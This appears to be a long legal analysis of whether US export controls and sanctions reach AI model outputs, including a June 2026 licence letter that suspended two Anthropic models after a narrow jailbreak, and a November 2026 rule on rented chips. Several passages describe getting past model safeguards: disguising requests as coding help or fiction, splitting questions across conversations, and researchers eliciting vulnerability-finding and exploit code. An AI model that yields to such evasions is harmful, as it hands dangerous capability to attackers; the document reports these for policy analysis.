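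The Institute also tested whether models produce such answers. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items fall under the ITAR, and it questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get round the models' safeguards. But they didn't build anything to check that the answers were right, and they withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules. The test is good evidence that models can produce controlled material, but weak evidence of how often they do so or how useful the material is, and outsiders can't repeat it.

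Officials who try to control access to a whole model face the problem that a customer who never sees the weights has arguably not received a release of the model. Treating each answer as technology avoids this problem, because the customer has plainly received the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* attributes this approach to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein but points out that it doesn't cover answers nobody has asked for yet. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and such answers are at most potential. By this reasoning, a provider may break the rules when its model describes a controlled process to someone, but not merely by offering a model that could.

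### One answer, step by step

Suppose the engineer in São Paulo asks the model in Virginia how to carry out a manufacturing process for a part on BIS's control list. A general account of why factories use the process would probably not be controlled. Correct instructions for making the part to the listed standard probably would be, because they are necessary for its production. It's unclear how the definition applies to instructions that don't work. Instructions that would ruin the part aren't necessary for making it, but a mostly correct answer could still save an engineer months.

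Under the EAR, a controlled output may need a licence only for some destinations. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of certain biological technologies, which Americans may send without a licence to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Under the ITAR, by contrast, virtually every export of technical data to a foreign person needs the State Department's authorisation.

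The provider's best defence will often be that the information was already public. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the EAR exclude technology that someone has made available without restrictions on passing it on, for instance in an open library, at a conference or on a public website. Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers repeat public information. If the engineer's answer only restates a chapter from a library book, it isn't subject to the EAR.

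A model can combine or extend facts from many sources to produce something that appears in none of them. The Law Reform Institute argues that the result can be new controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues agree, but two of the three work at the Institute, so their opinion is not independent. The argument is stronger when a model works out a missing step than when it puts published steps in order. In the second case, the provider can reply that every piece is exempt, and the text of the exclusion doesn't mention compilations.

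A provider might argue instead that its answers are themselves published, since the regulation's list of channels includes subscriptions open to any individual who wants them. But a journal's subscribers all receive the same articles, whereas a model writes each answer for one customer. If the engineer then posted the answer on a public website, the information would seem to be published from then on, although this wouldn't excuse the original transfer. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion is narrower. It depends on specific channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research, so a fact from an ordinary website may be exempt under the EAR and still count as technical data under the ITAR.

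If the model's answer is controlled and unpublished, someone has exported it. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending, which here means the company behind the model rather than the engineer. The Law Reform Institute calls this the most defensible reading when one company both develops and runs a closed model, because that company chooses the safeguards and decides who gets access.

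The exporter is harder to identify when one company develops the model and another deploys it. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS seems the more likely exporter because only it sends the answers, but Anthropic trained the model and sets some of the conditions of access. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the developer or the deployer could be responsible.

BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew about it, so a provider may be liable even if the engineer tricked the model into answering. Knowledge does matter for criminal charges, which require a wilful violation, and for end-use controls, which can cover technology that isn't on the list. British law applies a similar test to the export of AI systems themselves. According to Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, a company may need a licence to export a system if it knows or suspects that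 the outputs could support a programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs when the Institute wrote its article, so a provider that wanted to comply would have had to work through these steps on its own.

### Checking answers at the scale of an API

An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled. Reviewing 100,000 answers at two hours each would keep 100 full-time analysts busy for about a year, and customers expect a reply within seconds, so in practice software would have to do the checking.

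Models might be able to do part of the classification. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a think-tank brief, describes a test of whether models could classify items at all, in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 sample questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. The model sometimes relied on hints, such as figures in the question that matched a threshold in the control list. The researchers concluded that a proper test needs real BIS data or descriptions with plenty of irrelevant detail. Customers' conversations would be even harder to classify, since customers don't write them as item descriptions.

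Classifying content perfectly would not be enough to determine whether an answer requires a licence, because that also depends on who receives it. Nobody can reliably infer a customer's nationality from a technical question, and customers can hide their location. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not screen its users by nationality, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Passport checks would help, but they identify the person who opened the account, and a colleague may be using it.

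Providers build filters mainly to stop dangerous answers, such as instructions for a bomb, but the control lists cover a great deal of ordinary aerospace, electronics and manufacturing knowledge. A filter strict enough to catch all of it would make the model useless to many legitimate engineers. A looser filter can miss requests that users disguise as coding help or fiction. The Law Reform Institute cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70 per cent of the time. An engineer could also spread a question over several conversations, none of which would look controlled by itself.

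A provider can use logs of customers' questions and the model's replies to find and report a violation, though by then the answer has left the country. The logs may be the only evidence, because a conversation with a model, unlike a shipment or a meeting, leaves very few other traces for investigators to find. A provider that promises not to keep its customers' conversations gives up that evidence.

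Testing a model before release can itself produce controlled information. To find out whether a model will help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, evaluators have to ask it to, and showing the result to a foreign specialist may require a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first licence can take a month or more, while developers want to finish testing within weeks. OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a submission to the White House in October 2025. BIS can grant authorisations that last several years, which would help a stable team of evaluators more than one that brings in new people for each model. The same rules give companies a reason to test, since they may be liable for a released model's outputs to foreign customers.

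The Law Reform Institute wants the government to concentrate on the most sensitive fields and accept imperfect compliance elsewhere. It also wants officials to consider whether foreign models can produce comparable answers, because if they can, a licence requirement for American providers would protect very little.

### Does sanctions law protect text written on request?

US sanctions law has an exemption for publications that might seem to cover AI-written text. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings with countries such as Iran during a declared emergency. In 1988, after officials had seized shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "informational materials". Congress extended the exemption in 1994 to newer media such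 as television broadcasts, according to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024).

The exemption limits the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers these sanctions. BIS acts under a different statute, and the EAR have no such limit, as the Harvard Law Review points out. The exemption would therefore not help a provider that needed a BIS licence to answer the engineer in São Paulo. It matters for customers in places under Treasury sanctions, where even a harmless answer may be a forbidden service.

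From the start, OFAC has interpreted the exemption as covering only finished works. Its Iran rule, which FindLaw reproduces, excludes material "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, as well as help in creating such material. An AI-written novel already on sale could qualify like any other book. A model's answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it, so it falls outside the exemption under OFAC's wording.

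The closest court decision is *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), which concerned a planning program called ChemPlan. Users could enter their own figures and get customised reports on what a chemical would cost to make. Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, sold Iran's state petrochemical company a subscription for $64,000 in 1997, and a new agreement in 2008 set the fee at $270,000. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his convictions, holding that OFAC may not regulate mass-produced informational materials but may regulate those that a seller tailors to one purchaser.

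An AI answer is even more clearly made to order than ChemPlan was. But Amirnazmi was selling the program, so the judges didn't have to decide whether one of its reports would have been exempt. They also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024 but left earlier decisions standing, so a court outside the Third Circuit could now reconsider the question. OFAC could still make the judges' other argument, that Congress corrected some of OFAC's narrow interpretations in 1994 and left this one alone.

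Under the definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 560.315*, a technical answer loses the exemption, even as a finished document, if the government controls its export on non-proliferation or anti-terrorism grounds. The Justice Department's rule on selling Americans' sensitive data to certain foreign buyers has a narrower definition. eCFR's *§ 202.226 Information or informational materials* covers only expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. In one of the rule's examples, a dataset that a seller agrees to compile to the buyer's specifications isn't exempt because it doesn't exist when the parties make their agreement.

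Some commentators think the exemption should cover more. *OFAC Notable Applications of Definition of Information or Informational Materials* notes that the statute sets no limit on what can count as informational material. The Harvard Law Review considers model outputs arguably covered and notes that a company made this argument in a June 2026 lawsuit against the Commerce Department. The company will have to explain why a limit on sanctions powers should bind an agency that relied on a different statute. A provider could also invoke the First Amendment directly. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that it may give outputs some protection. Amirnazmi chose not to make a First Amendment argument, so the Third Circuit's decision doesn't settle whether it does.

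### Laws that attach duties to outputs

US export controls cover a model's answer only if it contains listed information or goes to a forbidden user or use. Other governments have written laws that apply to AI outputs as such. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes China's laws as covering outputs more completely than any other country's, because two sets of enforced rules require labels on them. Under Article 2(1)(c), the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) outside the EU when people use their system's output inside it.

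A recruitment firm in São Paulo might rank job applicants for an employer in Lisbon using a system that runs in Virginia, so that only the ranking enters the EU. The EU AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants as high-risk and sets duties for their providers and deployers, including record-keeping and human oversight. Without Article 2(1)(c), the employer could avoid these rules by hiring a foreign contractor to run the system. According to the Act's preamble, the clause is there to prevent this kind of evasion. The ranking contains no controlled technology, so its content would not require a US export licence.

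The clause applies based on the kind of system and where people use its output, so regulators don't have to classify each answer. It doesn't stop anyone from selling outputs to Europeans. But a provider often can't tell where a customer will use an answer, much as an American exporter can't be sure who is asking. The preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, which would excuse a provider whose answer ended up there by accident, but the article itself doesn't contain that word.

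## What happened when the United States required licences for access to two models?

Controlling individual answers requires checking them one by one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead restricted two whole models from the American company Anthropic, even though nearly all of their users received only answers. The restriction lasted 18 days and ended before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

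### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US and British governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

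Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the concern on to officials, according to Reddie.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and how the company responded. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). An official gave Axios a similar account (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix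 the flaws in it. According to the think tank CEPA, less than 24 hours passed between the corporate complaint and the shutdown, which left little time to settle the matter.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specific transactions, without issuing a public rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately and included deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to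 check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night but kept its other models available.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also made Fable block harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, and Fable remained unavailable.

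Accounts differ on how the episode ended for Mythos. In a letter of 30 June, which Baran quotes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence. Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. It also announced that access to Mythos was "restored", but this applied only to the US organisations the government had approved on 26 June. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its other partners, so those abroad still couldn't use Mythos despite the lifted licence requirement.

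Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### What the two legal grounds require

Lutnick cited section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act and section 744.22 of the EAR. Section 4817 covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It requires the president to lead a process in which several departments identify these technologies. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would work. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce must then control the technologies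 identified, and it may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". When it decides how strict to be, it must consider which countries already face restrictions, who might use the technology, and for what purpose.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered at a hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with section 4817, which allows interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that sets out the interagency process. Commerce could reply that an interim control would be useless if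 officials had to finish a public consultation before issuing it. That is a fair reason to postpone public comment, but a weaker reason to leave out the other departments, which Commerce could have consulted within days.

Commerce also cannot use section 4817 to control anything exempt under section 1702(b) of IEEPA, the sanctions statute, including informational materials protected by the Berman Amendment. The EAR in general may have no such limit, as the Harvard Law Review maintains. A challenger would still have to show that a model, or an answer it writes to order, counts as informational material, and the Third Circuit's decision on tailored reports in *Amirnazmi* suggests that it does not.

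Section 744.22 has a narrower purpose and no consultation requirement. Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the agency may tell a company that "specific" exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The intended use of the item doesn't matter if the user is one of these organisations.

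Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of user, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the fear had a factual basis in the models' reported offensive abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

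Commerce's best reply is that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. A GRU officer who wanted Fable would be unlikely to disclose that job when registering, and could use an account in a Canadian's name, so a ban limited to users in Russia would achieve very little. Even so, it is a stretch to call all exports to all foreigners "specific exports". Under the rule, BIS must also review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which would have applied even if Anthropic had sought a licence for a Canadian member of its own staff. Commerce eventually restored access by withdrawing the requirement.

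Both provisions apply to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and neither lets BIS turn another kind of transaction into an export by issuing a letter. The restriction on ordinary users therefore depended on whether Anthropic exported something when it answered a foreigner's request.

### Whether access releases the model

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. Lutnick named the models in his letter but did not explain which of these he meant. If he meant the weights, Anthropic could arguably have kept serving customers abroad, because those customers never received the weights. But a company facing criminal penalties was unlikely to test that reading over a weekend. The second letter made it fairly clear that he meant access to the running model, since he wrote of permitting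 trusted partners to "access" Mythos.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996. Lutnick also didn't name any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

The other gap concerns the release, which must reveal technology or source code under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2016) that a visitor who briefly sees a machine hasn't necessarily received the information needed to build one. Someone using Fable doesn't see its weights, source code or architecture (the plan of how the model's parts connect). The Harvard Law Review calls treating the exchange as a release of the model a considerable stretch.

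BIS also confirmed in 2016 that the EAR don't control services as such, with two narrow exceptions, and it encouraged anyone who later thought a government action contradicted this to contact the agency. That statement and the three advisory opinions on cloud computing were still in place, so Anthropic and its customers had good reason to believe that a subscription wasn't an export.

Commerce might argue that access amounts to a release because a customer can use a model's answers to train another model. The Harvard Law Review counters this with a comparison to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If anything, the comparison understates Anthropic's case, because the foreigner has the whole working program, while a Fable user has no part of the model.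 But the comparison helps Anthropic only with users inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

The access theory is also hard to reconcile with the EAR's exclusion for published material, which Anthropic could plausibly have invoked, according to the Harvard Law Review. If Anthropic released the model every time it answered a request, it had released Fable to any member of the public who opened an account, and that begins to look like publication. Commerce could object that people may freely pass on published technology and customers can't pass on Fable, but the reason they can't is that they never received it.

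American law can restrict an online service without calling it an export. Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, cover certain cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so Commerce can't simply adopt the same approach.

### The argument from dangerous outputs

The government has a better argument if the controlled item is the model's output. The EAR cover equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's answers arguably count as information necessary to develop or use them. Working exploit code would be the most obvious example, and the user plainly receives it. Mayer Brown suggests a similarly narrow reading, that BIS was targeting the models' offensive cyber outputs without claiming power over AI models generally.

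On this view, Commerce blocked all access as a precaution until it trusted the filters, because nobody could know in advance which answers would be dangerous. Whether that was reasonable depends on how badly the filters had failed. Fable and Mythos were the same model, so a bypass that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

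Anthropic's tests point to something much smaller. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also says that Commerce's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a clear motive to publish such results, because the government had just shut down its main product, but officials didn't publish evidence against them. If the results are right, the ban kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have got the same help from a Chinese company's model.

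Urgency is a more persuasive reason for acting by letter. The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. A public rule takes far longer than that to make, while an is-informed letter takes effect the same day. But a ban on foreigners was an odd way to protect the government in the meantime, because its terms would have let every American keep using Fable, including any American criminal who had learned the jailbreak. The letter closed that gap only because Anthropic couldn't obey it without shutting out Americans too.

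The narrow reading also doesn't match what Lutnick wrote. He required a licence before a foreigner could use Fable for anything, including a recipe or a translation. Most of the answers he blocked were only potential ones, which BIS doesn't count as released. A rule about dangerous outputs would have had to describe them. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could identify the technical characteristics that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, so that all developers would know what was controlled. The outputs theory could support a control like that, but not the ban of 12 June.

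### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The American company makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It claimed that losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion's lawyers argued that the company had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. They asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that they would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

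Legion was well placed to test the government's theory because its foreign developers lived in an allied country that section 744.22 doesn't list, and they used Fable without handling its weights. A judge would almost certainly have had to accept that either access to the model or its answers counted as an export to rule for the government. Anthropic would have been the more obvious plaintiff, but it was negotiating with the administration and publicly thanked it for working to resolve the matter.

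The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No judge ruled on the release theory, the missing interagency review or the exemption for informational materials. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling from this case to rely on, and its own case may also end without one, since Commerce can withdraw a letter faster than a court can decide a case.

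### Staff, customers and the approved list

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access along with everyone else, but the legal basis for cutting off some of them was much firmer. Some engineers work directly with the weights, which is the kind of access the export rules most plainly cover, and the Harvard Law Review agrees that access to weights is probably a release. Under the letter, a researcher with a green card could have kept working while a colleague on a work visa could not. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the flaw, and that over time it would make it very hard for American AI companies to keep foreign talent. Commerce waited two weeks before exempting these employees.

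The letter's terms allowed American customers to use both models, but they lost access anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users. Even a check on the account holder could miss foreign users, since Legion could have passed one as an American company while its Canadian developers used the models.

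The shutdown also took a defensive tool away from people who protect computer systems, including those in allied countries. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hindering legitimate security work.

The exemption of 26 June was easier to apply because it mostly didn't depend on nationality. Once an organisation was on the list, its foreign employees could use Mythos too. A provider can check an organisation's name against a list in minutes, but Anthropic had no way to check the citizenship of what it called hundreds of millions of people. The drawback is that the government picks the customers, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A list also suits a model with a few hundred institutional users much better than one for the general public, which may be why Commerce never tried it for Fable.

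A developer can end up with a similar list without receiving a letter. According to Mayer Brown, a second AI company announced on the same day that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who those partners were. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, identifies one of the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The firm argues that the threat of criminal penalties makes a voluntary framework coercive in practice. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the president signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of models.

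## Do US rules on rented chips also reach the sale of model outputs?

Five months after the letter to Anthropic, BIS restricted another kind of remote use, the rental of advanced American chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy these chips had been renting them in other countries, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for the larger of these rentals. The rule may also cover a company that runs its own model on such chips and sells Chinese customers only the outputs. That depends on a clause about customers that "provide" models, and the clause can be read in two ways.

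### Renting chips in third countries

US export controls have kept China's AI companies from freely buying the most advanced chips since 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore couldn't get round the controls by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule was abandoned, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

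A Singaporean company could still buy the chips legally and rent them out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described this route to Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. An engineer in Shenzhen would log in remotely, load a program and data, and use the chips almost as if they were on site.

The best available figures are estimates. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) reports an analysis by the investment bank Natixis, which cites a think tank's estimate that chips rented overseas provide 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could provide 32 per cent by 2027. South-East Asia hosts about two-thirds of this rented capacity. Natixis itself links 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, counting only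 known owners and tenants. The share would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The range is wide because data centres rarely disclose their tenants.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has agreed to lease 100,000 chips in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Many Chinese companies trained their models abroad and ran them at home, where weaker chips were good enough. But companies can also use rented chips to produce outputs. Moonshot AI held talks about renting at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models to users.

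Companies had good reason to think these rentals were lawful. In its 2009 advisory opinion, BIS had said providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The 2023 rule made this less certain because it restricted chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A chip that a data centre buys to rent to one Chinese tenant is arguably "for" that tenant, but the rule didn't expressly mention rental.

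In August 2026, Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the growing risks of using South-East Asian computing power, still described most rentals as not directly illegal. It listed three exceptions: rentals by blacklisted companies, the use of shell companies to hide who controls a customer, and smuggling the chips into China. It also reported that BIS enforcement staff had begun an inquiry into rentals. The inquiry came after Michael Kratsios, a White House official, publicly accused Moonshot of training a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to evade US controls.

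### What the November rule requires

The new BIS control applies to the chips. Under section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to or for restricted-country companies. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

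Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with 758 H100s, which fit in 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, or with five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Tencent's 100,000 chips would total more than 130 times the threshold even if they were all H100s.

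An operator can't avoid the threshold just by splitting the chips between buildings. BIS adds up the access that restricted-country companies receive across "linked" data centres. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. The sites need only be linked digitally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computers that serve restricted-country customers separate from the rest.

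BIS expects a company that sells chips to a data centre to obtain the data centre's records of checks on its customers. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries, which is broader than asking where a customer has its headquarters. According to the National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

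The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Whoever holds the chips at that point needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, so Oracle's ownership wouldn't exempt its deal with Tencent.

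Data centres that already provide this much computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Some have started looking for other customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in the week after BIS released the rule. The rule can't explain all of the drop, since prices had started falling in October. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in the region it was temporarily suspending shipments.

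BIS also announced that it reads the 2023 rule as already requiring a seller to have a licence if a restricted-country company was the purchaser or the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of a data centre's computing power. The 50 per cent test depends on the company's share of the data centre, so a Chinese company that rents 60 of a small data centre's 100 H100s exceeds it while using less than a tenth of the computing power that would trigger section 744.24.

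Before BIS released the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. At a large data centre, Chinese companies could stay within that quota and still exceed the new threshold. At a site with 1,600 H100s, for example, they could rent 784.

Chips rented from data centres in the United States appear to fall outside these rules. Installing a chip there isn't an export, and the National Law Review concludes that the new rule doesn't by its terms cover such rentals. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without the licence it would need to rent them in Singapore, provided it wasn't on a blacklist and didn't use them for weapons or military intelligence. The difference is odd, since the computing power is the same, but it may exist because BIS was trying to stop Chinese companies from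 using third countries to avoid its controls on chip exports.

### Ranking products and writing text

BIS made one exception based on how rented chips are used. A data centre doesn't need a licence under section 744.24 for computing power that a restricted-country company uses only for a "commercial recommender system". The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting or recommending what a business offers, such as goods or videos. A Chinese online shop could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia without this licence to decide which shoes to show each visitor.

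The word "exclusively" makes the exception narrow. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that systems that generate text, images, audio, video, software or other new content do not qualify. If the shop's system also wrote descriptions of the shoes, it would lose the exception. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer receives, and what checks the supplier made.

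The preamble, in which BIS explains the rule, conflicts with the exception. According to Katten, under the preamble operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Under the rule's text, they don't need one if they report the arrangement. American courts normally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, so a data centre operator relying on the exception has the better argument. But BIS decides on the operator's future licence applications, and Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

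The exception covers ranking but leaves generation controlled, whether the customer is training a system or running one. Chinese companies therefore can't avoid the rule by training generative models at home and renting foreign chips only to run them. But a company that rents 1,000 H100s to run its own chatbot is still renting chips. The exception doesn't settle what happens when the data centre runs the chatbot and the Chinese company buys only the answers.

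### Does a seller of answers "provide" a model?

The rule also covers indirect access, which BIS addressed by looking at what customers outside the restricted countries do for companies inside them. Otherwise, a Chinese company could hire a Singaporean contractor to rent the chips, train a model and send back the weights, and the data centre's records would show only a Singaporean customer.

Law firms describe the clause in slightly different words. Katten writes that it applies to a customer that "trains models for, participates in training for or provides models to" a restricted-country company. WilmerHale refers to a customer "training or providing AI models". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) writes that a licence is needed when someone uses remote access "to train or supply models". All three descriptions cover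 the contractor who sends weights to China, but they leave open whether a company provides a model when it keeps the weights and sells only answers.

On the narrow reading, providing a model means handing it over. The clause mentions providing models alongside training them, which suggests that BIS was thinking of a contractor who makes a model for a Chinese client. A customer who buys answers receives no part of the model and, unlike a tenant, can't choose which program the chips run or use them to train a system of its own design. In its conditions for approved data centres under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS said that API access to models was not prohibited. If it meant to restrict such access in November 2026, it would probably have said so plainly.

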